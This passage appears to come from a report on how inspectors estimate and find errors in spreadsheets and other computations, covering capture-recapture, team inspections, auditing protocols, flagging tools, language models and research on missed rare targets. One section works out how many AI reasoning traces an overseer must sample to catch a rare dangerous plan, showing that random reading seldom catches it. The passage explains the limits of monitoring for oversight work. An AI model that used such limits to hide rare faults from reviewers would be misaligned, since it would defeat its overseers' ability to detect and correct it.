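Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a large budget, and the treasurer finds 15 of them along with 12 natural errors. If the treasurer found the same 75% of the natural errors, there were 12 / 0.75 = 16 of them, so four should remain. The colleague then has to remove all 20 planted errors, including the five the treasurer missed.

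The estimate depends on natural errors being about as easy to notice as the planted ones. Suppose the budget contained 12 natural errors as easy as the planted ones, and 15 harder ones that the treasurer had only a 20% chance of noticing. The treasurer would expect to find 12 errors, nine easy and three hard. The treasurer would again estimate a total of 16, with four remaining, but the true total would be 27, with 15 remaining.

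The mistake is probably in that direction, because planted errors tend to be simple. Aurigemma and Panko also note that the person planting errors may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. One example is a missing cost that nobody remembers, since planting an omission means deleting a cost the planter already knows about.

### Comparing two inspectors' finds

Two inspectors can estimate what they both missed without planting anything, as long as they work separately and keep their own lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

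Let N be the unknown number of errors, and let the inspectors have detection rates p and q. They find about n1 = pN and n2 = qN errors. If their finds are independent, about m = pqN errors appear on both lists. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third removes both detection rates:

N ≈ n1·n2/m

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreaders in the 1970s. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) proves that the estimate is very likely to be proportionally close to the true number if there are enough errors, the proofreaders work independently, and each is as likely to notice one error as another.

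Suppose the treasurer finds 12 errors in a budget and the bookkeeper finds 10, with eight on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so one should remain. Multiplying the four errors only the treasurer found by the two only the bookkeeper found, then dividing by the eight they share, gives the remainder directly, as 4 × 2/8 = 1.

If the budget also omitted ten costs that neither person could have noticed, neither list would change. The estimate would still be one remaining error, but there would actually be 11.

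Errors that are hard to find but not invisible cause a milder version of the problem. Two independent inspectors with Anderson's detection rates would each find about 5.5 of the 15 errors, and about 2.6 would be on both lists. Putting these expected counts into the formula gives 11.4 errors in total. Having found about eight between them, the inspectors would conclude that three remained when nearly seven did. Both inspectors tend to find the same easy errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated detection rates too high.

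One possible remedy is to estimate easy and hard errors separately. A 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, illustrates this with an invented program containing 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium ones and 200 hard ones. A single estimate for all the errors, based on what two debuggers found, comes to about 1,706 instead of 2,000. Separate estimates give the exact totals for easy and medium errors, but the method gives no estimate for hard errors because one debugger found none of them.

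Chance also affects the estimate when the overlap is small. In another of that report's examples, a program has 100 errors. One person finds 20 and another finds 25. If six errors are on both lists, the estimate is 83. Five shared errors would give 100, and four would give 125. A common correction, which also avoids dividing by zero when the lists share no errors, is (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. For the treasurer and bookkeeper it gives 14.9 instead of 15. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes using the correction to count links in a citation network from two automatic searches.

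The formula can also overestimate the number of undetected errors. If the treasurer looks mostly at data and the bookkeeper mostly at formulas, few errors will appear on both lists, even if the two of them together missed very few. If they talk during the inspection, the formula will tend to underestimate, because the same errors end up on both lists.

Tests with known errors suggest that capture-recapture usually underestimates how many errors a document contains. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used inspections by software professionals at NASA, who read requirements documents whose naturally occurring errors were already known to the researchers. The typical estimate was too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors, and the researchers considered no version of the method accurate enough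 for groups that small. With four or five inspectors, versions that allowed some errors to be harder to find than others had a median estimation error of 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes underestimates to assumptions that software inspections do not fully meet.

These results favour using four separate inspectors rather than two where the stakes justify the expense. Panko, in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, recommends having several people inspect the same spreadsheet independently, partly because comparing the errors each person finds can indicate how many remain. An estimate from only two inspectors is better treated as a minimum, unless they searched in very different ways.

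A method that takes much less effort is to ask inspectors to estimate what share of the errors they found. If someone found 15 and guesses that this is 75% of them, the implied total is 20. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) tested this with 30 professional engineers inspecting code at Bosch Telecom. The median error in the implied totals was zero. This is a surprisingly good result, but large overestimates and underestimates can still give a median of zero, so one inspector's guess may be far off. The engineers were also using checklists on code, and people reading an unfamiliar kind of material may judge their own performance less accurately.

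### How many traces to sample

An overseer with a million reasoning traces can't inspect them all and may read a random sample instead. Suppose a fault is present in a share f of the traces, and a reader who sees a faulty trace notices the fault with probability d. Each trace read then has a chance fd of revealing the fault, and the chance of at least one find in n traces is

1 − (1 − fd)^n

This is the compounding formula again, but here a larger n helps. A 95% chance of at least one find requires an n of about 3/(fd), because (1 − fd)^n is then about 5%.

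If a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 traces and a reader detects it 40% of the time, the reader must check about 7,500 traces for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At ten minutes per trace, that would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks of 40 hours. A perfect reader would need about 3,000 traces and 500 hours. A trace as long as a novel would take far more than ten minutes to read.

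The sample of 7,500 would contain seven or eight faulty traces, and the reader would notice three of them on average. If the reader also wrongly flagged 1% of sound traces, there would be about 75 false alarms to investigate alongside those three.

Sampling works much better for frequent faults. If one trace in 20 is faulty, about 150 traces are enough at the same detection rate, which takes 25 hours to read. If the detection rate is known, a reader can also use a sample to estimate roughly how common such a fault is. For example, a reader who usually notices 40% of faults and finds them in eight of 200 traces can estimate that about 20 of the 200 are faulty. Such an estimate is often enough to decide whether a system generally works well.

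Finding no faults in a sample is weaker evidence when readers miss some of the faults they see. Someone who reads 300 random traces and finds nothing can rule out, at 95% confidence, a fault rate above about 1% if they detect every fault. If they detect only 40% of faults, the limit rises to about 2.5%, so a million traces could include 25,000 faulty ones. If readers never notice a certain kind of fault, a clean sample of any size provides no evidence of how common it is.

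Sampling offers little protection when a single missed case is enough to cause serious harm. If one trace in a set of 100,000 shows a model planning something dangerous, a random sample of 7,500 has a 7.5% chance of including it. A reader who sees that trace has a 40% chance of noticing the problem, so the overall chance of catching it is 3%. Reading all 100,000 traces once would take nearly 17,000 hours and raise the chance only to 40%. Six complete and independent readings would raise it to 95% but take 100,000 hours. Software could screen the traces first, but its detection rate would then limit what people find.

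Engineers have a similar problem with life-critical software, whose acceptable failure rate is extremely low. If testers detect every failure that occurs, they need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the level such software needs. They also argue that running several separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because experiments cannot show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

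## Choosing an inspection method

Anyone organising an inspection has to decide how many people will read the computation, what each will look for, whether they will meet, and how much of the search to leave to software. Researchers have tested most of these choices on code and written specifications, so applying the results to spreadsheets or other kinds of computation takes some judgement.

### A Fagan inspection, step by step

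Michael Fagan developed the best-known method of team inspection at IBM in the 1970s. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) recommends it for spreadsheets, with teams inspecting formulas instead of lines of code.

A moderator runs the process, and in the planning step prepares the materials, finds inspectors and schedules the meetings. A team usually has three or four people, including the person who built the spreadsheet. At an overview meeting, they learn what the spreadsheet is for and take on roles. One inspector is the reader, who explains the formulas aloud, and another is the recorder, who writes down the errors.

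Each inspector then prepares alone. Fagan wanted inspectors to use this time to understand the material and to wait until the meeting to look for errors. In many later versions of his method, they also look for errors while preparing.

At the inspection meeting, the reader paraphrases the logic while the others look for errors. With the workshop budget, the reader might say that B4 adds the venue and the catering, which gives the others a chance to notice that it omits the printing cost in B3. Reading out only the label "Total cost" would hide the omission. The team discusses each error just long enough to identify it, because planning repairs would take up time when people are still alert enough to find more errors.

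The builder corrects the errors after the meeting. In the follow-up step, someone checks the corrections, because people sometimes replace one error with another, as they did in Bishop and McDaid's experiment. The team also records its findings and how long the inspection took, so that the organisation can improve the next one.

Panko cites research on proofreading to dispute the common belief that people are bad at catching their own errors. But people have trouble recognising their own omissions, so the team should not count on the organiser to remember the speaker's fee.

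Preparation and the meeting should each last no more than about two hours, because people lose vigilance. The recommended pace is 100 to 200 lines an hour, so a two-hour session covers at most 200 to 400 lines. Aurigemma and Panko give a stricter limit of about 100 statements per session.

The limit on pace comes from industrial data that Panko collects. In Russell's data, inspectors found 3.7 errors per 100 lines when working at 150 lines an hour, and 0.8 at 750. Basili and Perricone reported a fall from 1.6 to 0.6 as the pace rose from 50 to 200 lines an hour. These figures are errors found per line, not the share of errors found, so they could exaggerate the benefit of going slowly if teams slowed down for code they expected to be bad. Still, the fall of more than three quarters in Russell's data is too large to dismiss.

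One round of team inspection usually finds 60% to 80% of the errors in software, but it is labor-intensive. Aurigemma and Panko report that, in one author's experience, commercial spreadsheet inspections took teams of three to five about 50 hours per person, or 150 to 250 hours in total. They also cite audits of moderate-sized spreadsheets at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam that took 25 to 75 hours.

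### The Powell, Baker and Lawson protocol

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, describe a much cheaper procedure, in which software directs the auditor's attention before any systematic reading. They designed it for finished workbooks whose builders are not available to answer questions. The auditor works through eleven steps:

1. Run two programs, XL Analyst and Spreadsheet Professional.
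2. Copy selected results to a record sheet.
3. Write down the purpose of the workbook and of each sheet.
4. Note which Excel functions the workbook uses.
5. Follow up XL Analyst's warnings.
6. Look for errors in Spreadsheet Professional's maps.
7. Follow up the cells that fail Spreadsheet Professional's calculation tests.
8. Read every formula not yet reviewed.
9. Change inputs and see whether the outputs respond sensibly.
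10. Rate the design of the workbook.
11. Record the time taken and any comments.

A map shows each cell as a label, a number or a formula, and marks which formulas are copies. If a row of monthly totals contains eleven copied formulas and one typed number, the number stands out. The calculation tests check for 25 conditions, such as a formula that refers to a blank cell.

The auditors were business and engineering students or recent graduates, with several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training. They examined 50 working spreadsheets and found 483 errors, counting a mistake once even if someone had copied it into many cells. The errors affected 1.8% of formula cells.

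| How auditors found the error | Errors | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 214 | 44% |
| Calculation tests | 169 | 35% |
| XL Analyst's warnings | 14 | 3% |
| Reading the remaining formulas | 86 | 18% |

(These totals add up the paper's counts for each type of error. Its printed totals differ by up to three.)

The low figure for reading partly reflects the order of the steps, since readers could find only the errors that the software had not already led them to. The maps rarely raised false alarms, but 90% of the 62,719 flags from the calculation tests pointed to cells that the auditors considered correct. The tests also missed 64% of the cells that contained errors. Some kinds of flag were far more reliable. For example, 285 of the 316 flags for a reference to a blank cell were real reference errors, so an auditor with little time could start with those.

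Audits took 3.25 hours on average and ranged from 0.8 to 15.3 hours. Aurigemma and Panko doubt that this was long enough. Reading all 1,294 formulas in the median workbook in the average time would mean reading about 400 an hour, at least twice the recommended pace for code. However, only 105 to 193 of those formulas were not copies, depending on which program counted them. Reading only those would mean 30 to 60 an hour, well within the recommended pace, although the auditors also had to run the software and write up their findings. Powell and colleagues themselves suggest allowing 5 to 10 hours.

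A stronger objection is that the protocol found few omissions. They made up only 13 of the 483 errors, or 3%, far below the share in the laboratory experiments that Panko describes. The protocol defined an omission as a factor missing from a formula, and its auditors could not ask anyone what the workbook should contain. Another 182 errors were numbers typed into formulas, many of which may not have done any harm yet. Nobody inspected the same workbooks by another method, so the share of errors the protocol finds is unknown.

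### One reader or several

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. For each piece of code, the researchers randomly chose the number of teams (one or two) and the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four). When there were two teams, they also randomly chose whether the author would repair the code between the two teams' reviews. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

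Pairs of reviewers found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four. Repairing defects between inspections brought no clear benefit. With two-person teams, these repairs raised the median time from requesting an inspection to finishing the meeting from about 10 working days to 20, though only four inspections tested that arrangement.

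In a later analysis of the same inspections, the researchers found that the number of defects detected varied much more with the reviewers, the code and its author than with team structure. An organiser may therefore gain more from choosing a good reviewer than from adding an average one.

The result for teams of four is puzzling because reviewers on the same team rarely found the same defect, which normally suggests that many defects remain and that extra readers should help. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have dismissed real defects at their meetings, since they discarded more of the problems that members raised. The result could also be due to chance, because only 13 inspections used a single team of four. The researchers also did not know how many defects the code contained, so they could measure only the number found per thousand lines.

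Other evidence favors larger teams. In Weller's industrial records, which Panko cites, teams of four found 2.8 errors per 100 lines and teams of three found 1.8. In a laboratory experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%. Together, the studies strongly support adding a second reader, but give weaker support for adding a third or fourth.

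Extra readers can also help estimate how many defects remain, but only if they find some of the same ones. Porter and colleagues tried to do this with capture-recapture but gave it up, partly because inspectors often found entirely different defects.

### What each reader should look for

An organiser can let inspectors read freely, give everyone the same checklist, or assign each person a particular kind of error and a procedure for finding it. Porter and Votta compared all three in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. They repeated an earlier experiment on 48 graduate students, this time with 18 professional developers, who inspected specifications for an automobile cruise control and a water-level monitor. The researchers knew of 26 naturally occurring errors in one document and 42 in the other.

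Participants worked in teams of three. On teams with assigned procedures, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and another for missing or ambiguous functions. Among professionals, these teams found 38% of the errors, compared with 21% for teams that read freely or used checklists. Among students, they found 51%, compared with 35%. Teams with assigned procedures found more errors even though the procedures covered only about half of the errors that the checklist covered.

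Checklists were no better than free reading. Professionals did worse with them, averaging about 16% compared with 26% for free reading, though each figure comes from only four inspections. The checklist listed questions without explaining how to find the answers.

*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) tested a similar idea on code. Sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom worked in pairs. Both members of a pair used a 27-question checklist on one module. On a second module, one member took the perspective of a code analyst, writing down what each function did and comparing that with the specification, while the other took that of a tester, inventing test cases and working through the code by hand to find its output.

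The researchers ran the experiment three times. Average detection rates ranged from 58% to 78%, and pairs with assigned perspectives did better every time, although one of the three differences could easily have been due to chance. Reading took between 115 and 168 minutes per person with the checklist and between 133 and 151 with a perspective. Reviewers with perspectives spent less time per defect in all three runs.

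Laitenberger and colleagues mention two student experiments that found no advantage for assigned procedures in inspecting specifications, though a later analysis that pooled five experiments did favour them. None of this work used spreadsheets. Still, assigning perspectives takes little effort, and it suits errors that can't be seen in the sheet alone. For the workshop budget, one person could trace each total back to the cells it should include. Another could go through the contracts and emails to check that every promised payment appeared in the sheet, and would find that the speaker's fee was missing.

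How a spreadsheet is displayed also makes some difference. In the 1996 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, working on paper helped people find errors, but access to the formulas did not, so printing a small, important sheet is a simple precaution. Printing a large workbook hides the connections between its sheets. Powell and colleagues cite an experiment by Davis in which students judged a dependency diagram more useful than Excel's built-in tools for tracing dependencies between cells.

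### Whether to hold a meeting

Meetings are the slowest part of an inspection to arrange, and studies differ on how many defects they reveal. Porter and colleagues report that 30% of the defects found at Lucent first came up in a meeting. In the specification experiment, Porter and Votta report only 5% for professionals and 4% for students.

One paper's 30% is a share of the defects that teams found, while the other's 5% is a share of all known errors. The professional teams in the specification experiment found only about 27% of all known errors, so the meetings supplied nearly a fifth of what those teams found, which is much closer to 30%.

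Meetings also lose errors that a team member spotted beforehand. Porter and Votta found that professional teams left 6.7% of all known errors unreported in this way, slightly more than they first found in the meetings. Someone may have talked the member out of a correct finding, or the member may have forgotten why something looked wrong.

At Lucent, only 13% of the issues that reviewers raised during preparation were defects affecting how the code worked. Most of the others were false alarms or matters of style. Meetings removed about a quarter of the issues raised, including some of the false alarms.

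These results favour having people search separately and hand in written lists before any meeting. The organiser can then combine the lists and call a short meeting about disputed items. Keeping the original lists prevents findings from being lost and preserves the data needed for capture-recapture.

### Error-flagging software

Programs such as Spreadsheet Professional flag suspicious cells for a person to check. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara tested several of these tools on a version of a company's spreadsheet in which they had planted 17 errors. Aurigemma and Panko report that Excel Auditor scored lowest at 27%, Spreadsheet Detective scored 80%, and SpACE, a program built for British tax inspectors, scored highest at 84%. Nixon had planted the errors and also judged, for most of the tools, whether the tool had flagged them well enough, so the scores may be generous.

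Anderson ran 11 tools on the spreadsheet that 65 people had searched by hand. The tools found 27% of the errors on average and the people found 37%, but which group did better depended on the type of error. Tools caught the number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people. They caught an incorrect range 9% of the time, compared with 57% for people.

Aurigemma and Panko then tested Excel's error checker and Spreadsheet Professional on the 97 natural errors in their students' spreadsheets. Five students, who knew where the errors were, judged whether each tool had flagged them usefully. Aurigemma and Panko reported a success rate of 0.52%, or about one error in 200.

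The tools' detection rate of about 0.5% is not comparable with the 56% of errors that human inspectors found, because it counts every error ten times. It is five useful flags divided by 970, which is 97 errors multiplied by five students and two tools. One student reported all five flags, and the two tools never flagged the same error, so together they caught at most five of the 97 errors, or about 5%. The true figure may be lower, because the other four students saw no useful flags. People still did far better, but by a factor of at least 11 rather than 100.

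Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well these tools work, because experimenters tend to plant the kinds of errors the tools check for. Most of the students' natural errors were wrong plans, and software has nothing to flag when a formula neatly carries out a wrong plan. The test also left out the maps, which were the most productive step in the Powell protocol.

The software's success in that protocol is harder to explain. Even without the many numbers typed into formulas, which are easy to flag, the maps and both programs' tests still account for 80% of the errors found. One possible reason is that working spreadsheets contain long runs of copied formulas, where a broken pattern is easy to see, while the students' two-year income statements had few such runs. The auditors may also have missed most of the wrong plans, which would make the software's share look larger than it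 was.

A tool can also make its user less careful. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues recruited 59 people online to look for nine faulty formulas in a cost estimate from the Enron files. One group had no tool, and a second had a program that highlighted four of the nine faults and no correct cells. Another group had the same program but had to tick a box acknowledging that it detected only certain faults, and saw another warning when they tried to finish.

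| Group | Faults found, of nine | False alarms | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5.6 | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Tool | 4.1 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Tool with warnings | 6.3 | 3.2 | 10.9 |

People with the tool but no warnings mostly reported the four highlighted faults and stopped, confident that the tool had helped them find every fault. The manual's explanation of the tool's limits seemed to make little difference, but the on-screen warnings seem to have worked. The warned group did slightly better than people with no tool, though that difference could be due to chance.

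Mukhtar and colleagues arranged for the tool to miss more than half the faults, so their experiment shows that over-reliance can happen but doesn't measure how much harm a typical tool does. An organiser could reduce the risk by having people submit their own findings before they see any flags. This would save less time than showing the flags from the start, and the experiment did not test it.

### Language models as spreadsheet inspectors

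A language model can read labels and formulas together, so it is more likely than a rule-based tool to notice a wrong plan. The tests vary greatly in how much searching they require. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (Singha and Boateng, 2025) presents 618 formulas that produce runtime errors, so the fault is already visible. In one test in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, the researcher extracted the formulas from a sheet about triangles and asked models to check them. Four of the formulas contained planted errors. Neither test requires a model to find a silent error in a large workbook.

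*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight models on 100 debugging tasks, using workbooks in which financial experts had planted errors. The workbooks averaged 21 sheets, and the instructions did not say where the errors were or what kind to expect. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completely restoring 12 of the 100 workbooks and correcting, on average, half of the cells that needed to change. GPT-5.2 restored eight workbooks and Gemini 3.1 Pro seven.

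Complete restoration is a strict standard because one missed error or unwanted change anywhere in a workbook counts as failure. The 50% is not a detection rate, because a single wrong formula can alter hundreds of dependent cells. The benchmark gives no human score, and the developers of all three models have since released stronger ones. Its analysis of failures across all types of task may stay relevant for longer. In that analysis, models often inspected too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells. People in Bishop and McDaid's experiment also corrected fewer errors when they looked at fewer cells.

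### Rebuilding the calculation

An alternative to reading a spreadsheet is to build another one from the same requirements, give both the same inputs, and compare the two sets of results. The person rebuilding it should not look at the original formulas, because they might copy the mistakes. If the results differ, at least one spreadsheet is wrong.

Two independent versions of a calculation will usually disagree at first. If each cell has a 2% chance of error, as assumed earlier, a calculation of 100 cells has a 13% chance of being right, and two versions have only a 2% chance of both being right. Comparing subtotals as well as the final figure helps locate the errors. If the subtotals for venue costs match but those for all costs do not, the error lies somewhere between them.

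Rebuilding is a good way to find slips, wrong references and misunderstandings that only one builder had. A second builder who added up the workshop's costs afresh would almost certainly include the printing. If both people worked from the same list of costs, they would both miss the speaker's fee, but a rebuilder who started from the contracts and emails might find it. Comparing results cannot reveal a wrong number that both versions use as an input.

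People working separately can make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, and so can language models. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* reports a test in which models calculated what a builder should bid for a wall in granite and in brick. Sixteen models got both bids right. Mistral and an older version of GPT-4 gave the same wrong answers, £2,683.20 for granite and £2,371.20 for brick. Anyone comparing only those two models would have taken their agreement as confirmation that the answers were right.

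A complete rebuild takes about as much work as building the spreadsheet did, plus the time to trace each disagreement between the two versions. Rebuilding only the figures that a decision depends on takes less. Neither Aurigemma and Panko nor Panko alone measured how many errors a rebuild catches. Checking the parts that a later change should not have affected doesn't require a rebuild. Reviewers can rerun the old inputs and compare the outputs with the earlier ones.

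### Yields, hours and misses

For an important spreadsheet of moderate size, the evidence favours having two people read it separately, with different assignments, at no more than 200 formulas an hour. They can then check the maps and flags, and someone else can rebuild the main results from source documents. No experiment has tested that combination. The yields in the table come from different material, so they are not a sound basis for ranking methods with similar yields.

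| Method | Yield | Time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reading | About 60% of errors in small spreadsheets, with averages from 37% to 72% | About half an hour for a three-sheet exercise | Wrong logic, unfamiliar functions, omissions |
| Fagan-style team inspection | 60% to 80% of errors in code per round | About 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines of code at Lucent; 150 to 250 for a commercial spreadsheet inspection | Omissions that the requirements share, real errors dismissed at the meeting |
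| Two readers with assigned perspectives | Up to 78% of errors in code, better than checklists in three runs of three | 2.2 to 2.5 hours per reader, plus any meeting | Errors outside both assignments |
| Powell, Baker and Lawson protocol | 483 errors in 50 workbooks, share unknown | 3.25 hours on average; 5 to 10 suggested | Wrong plans, omissions |
| Error-flagging software | 27% to 84% of planted errors; at most 5% of natural ones in one test | Quick to run, slow to review when most flags are false | Wrong plans, omissions, plausible data |
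| Language model, early 2026 | 12 of 100 large workbooks fully repaired | Not reported | Errors in parts it does not inspect |
| Independent rebuilding | Not measured | About as long as the original took to build | Shared misunderstandings, wrong inputs |

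## Why inspectors miss visible errors, and how to notice it

An inspector can miss a visible error by never looking at it, or by looking at it and accepting it. Most spreadsheet experiments can't tell these failures apart, but visual search researchers can, because they track people's eyes during a search for a target among similar shapes.

### Overlooked errors and accepted errors

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched displays of 24 shapes for a T among Ls or an O among Qs. One display in five contained a target, and the students found 68% of the targets. In about 18% of the displays with a target, they never looked directly at it. In another 14%, they looked at it and still answered that there was none, which accounts for more than four in ten of the misses.

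Accepted errors are probably at least as common in spreadsheets, because checking a formula takes more judgement than checking a letter. Panko draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often answer an easier question without noticing the switch. In the workshop budget, a treasurer might confirm that 1,200 and 800 make 2,000 and move on, without asking whether those are all the costs. The quick answer feels as certain as a careful one would. Many of the errors that Allwood's mathematics students left behind had aroused no suspicion, and the students caught many others only because they paused to check for no particular reason. An inspector who checks only the formulas that look odd loses the chance to catch errors this way.

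According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. People miss faint targets more consistently, but drawing attention to those targets helped people find some of them. The spreadsheet maps described earlier may work in a similar way, by making a broken pattern stand out.

In two experiments cited by Becker and colleagues, using an eye tracker to show people where they hadn't yet looked did not make them search more thoroughly. A log of unopened cells might be more useful to a second reader, but that is untested. Some remedies for overlooked errors do have evidence behind them, including a slower pace, which is associated with finding more errors in industrial code inspections, and the assigned reading procedures that Porter and Votta tested on specifications.

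### Attention over a long session

Panko's 2016 review recommends limiting individual inspection to about an hour, half the limit in some of Panko's earlier advice. It reports that people find far fewer errors after that, but cites no experiment that measured the drop. Psychologists have long studied how well people watch for rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A spreadsheet also stays in view, so those studies may not apply to inspecting one. The one-hour limit is a sensible precaution, but this evidence doesn't establish that performance drops sharply at that point.

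*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that attention drifts during dull searches. The analysis covered 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online. Targets appeared in one display in ten for 27 of them and in half the displays for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else.

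People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses among people searching for rare targets. Leaving mind wandering out of the statistical models made them much worse at predicting which targets people would find, while leaving out rarity made them no worse. The experiment relied on people reporting their own thoughts and was the first to test this link, so it needs repeating.

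If the result holds for formulas, inspectors are most likely to lose focus during long runs of correct cells. Two inspectors could start at opposite ends of a workbook so that they don't both reach the same sheets when tired. This takes almost no extra effort, though nobody seems to have tested it.

### The rarity effect

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

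The effect also appears among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the clinic had missed 30% of the same ones, according to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a special reading session also differs from a working day in other ways.

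Particular kinds of target can be far rarer than targets in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a game in which they looked for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

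Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted about 1.8 standard deviations more evidence, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other shapes. The shift was larger in smaller studies, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The true shift may therefore be smaller, but it is almost certainly in the same direction.

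Two findings limit how far the laboratory figures apply to formulas. First, some misses are hasty key presses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people caught many of their misses when they could correct their last answer, and someone reading a spreadsheet can always go back. Second, Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every display whether they were right, perhaps because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Spreadsheet inspectors seldom get such feedback. But screening radiologists rarely get immediate feedback either, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

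None of the spreadsheet experiments described earlier varied how common the errors were. Participants were typically told to look for errors in a small sheet that contained many, so the average detection rate of 60% may be too high for a sheet with only a few errors left.

Rarity also affects how much an overseer has to sample. Suppose one item in 1,000 is faulty, and a reader caught 92% of the faults in a test set where faults were common. At that detection rate, the overseer would need to sample about 3,300 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, by the sampling formula given earlier. If the reader's detection rate falls to 27% when faults are this rare, as it did for the rarest items in the game, the overseer would need about 11,000.

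### Remedies for rarity

Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. For that change, the researchers inserted short bursts of displays with frequent targets and told people after each of those displays whether they were right. This also increased false alarms.

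Becker and colleagues instead scattered extra displays with planted targets through the search and circled the target after each one. In their first experiment, with 102 students, this worked about as well as a burst. In the eye-tracking experiment, it raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%, with no clear increase in false alarms. A further experiment suggested the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

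The planted targets helped only with targets of the same kind. When 67 students searched for Ts and Os but every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Similarly, planting only incomplete ranges in a spreadsheet could train inspectors to find incomplete ranges without helping them find wrong logic. The planted targets also outnumbered the real ones by 50 to 30, which would add a lot of work to a real audit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case, so a second inspector may be the simpler choice.

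Another remedy is to change the question. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which the rarity effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, rather than say whether a target was present. The effect returned in another experiment when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. An organiser could still ask each inspector to name the five most doubtful formulas on every sheet and have someone else check them against source documents. This would produce many false alarms, and it has not been tested on spreadsheets.

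Researchers have also reduced the effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. Doing this to working inspectors would be unwise, because it would give them good reason to distrust the next result they received.

### Accepting what a machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough. An inspector may accept a wrong suggestion or stop looking wherever the machine has flagged nothing.

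Panko describes a 2005 experiment in which Galletta and others found that students who used a grammar checker wrote essays with worse grammar than students who did not, because they often accepted wrong suggestions. Mukhtar and colleagues tested a program that highlighted only four of nine faults. People who used it without on-screen warnings found an average of 4.1 faults, about as many as the program highlighted.

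Current language models are much better than a 2005 grammar checker, so an inspector who accepts everything they propose will accept fewer mistakes. But the rarity effect suggests that when mistakes are rarer, people may catch a smaller share of them.

On-screen warnings have been tested as a remedy, but only in one experiment with one tool. Asking inspectors to submit their own findings before they see the machine's remains a plausible remedy. An organiser could also add a few deliberately wrong suggestions to the machine's output and count how many the inspector accepts, as long as someone removes those suggestions afterwards.

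### Errors with nothing to look at

Checking a spreadsheet more attentively does not help much with omissions, because there may be no wrong cell to notice. In an exercise by Panko and Sprague, people calculated a bid for a wall that a crew of two would build in three eight-hour days, at $10 an hour each. When they left something out, it was almost always the crew size, the number of days or the hours in a day.

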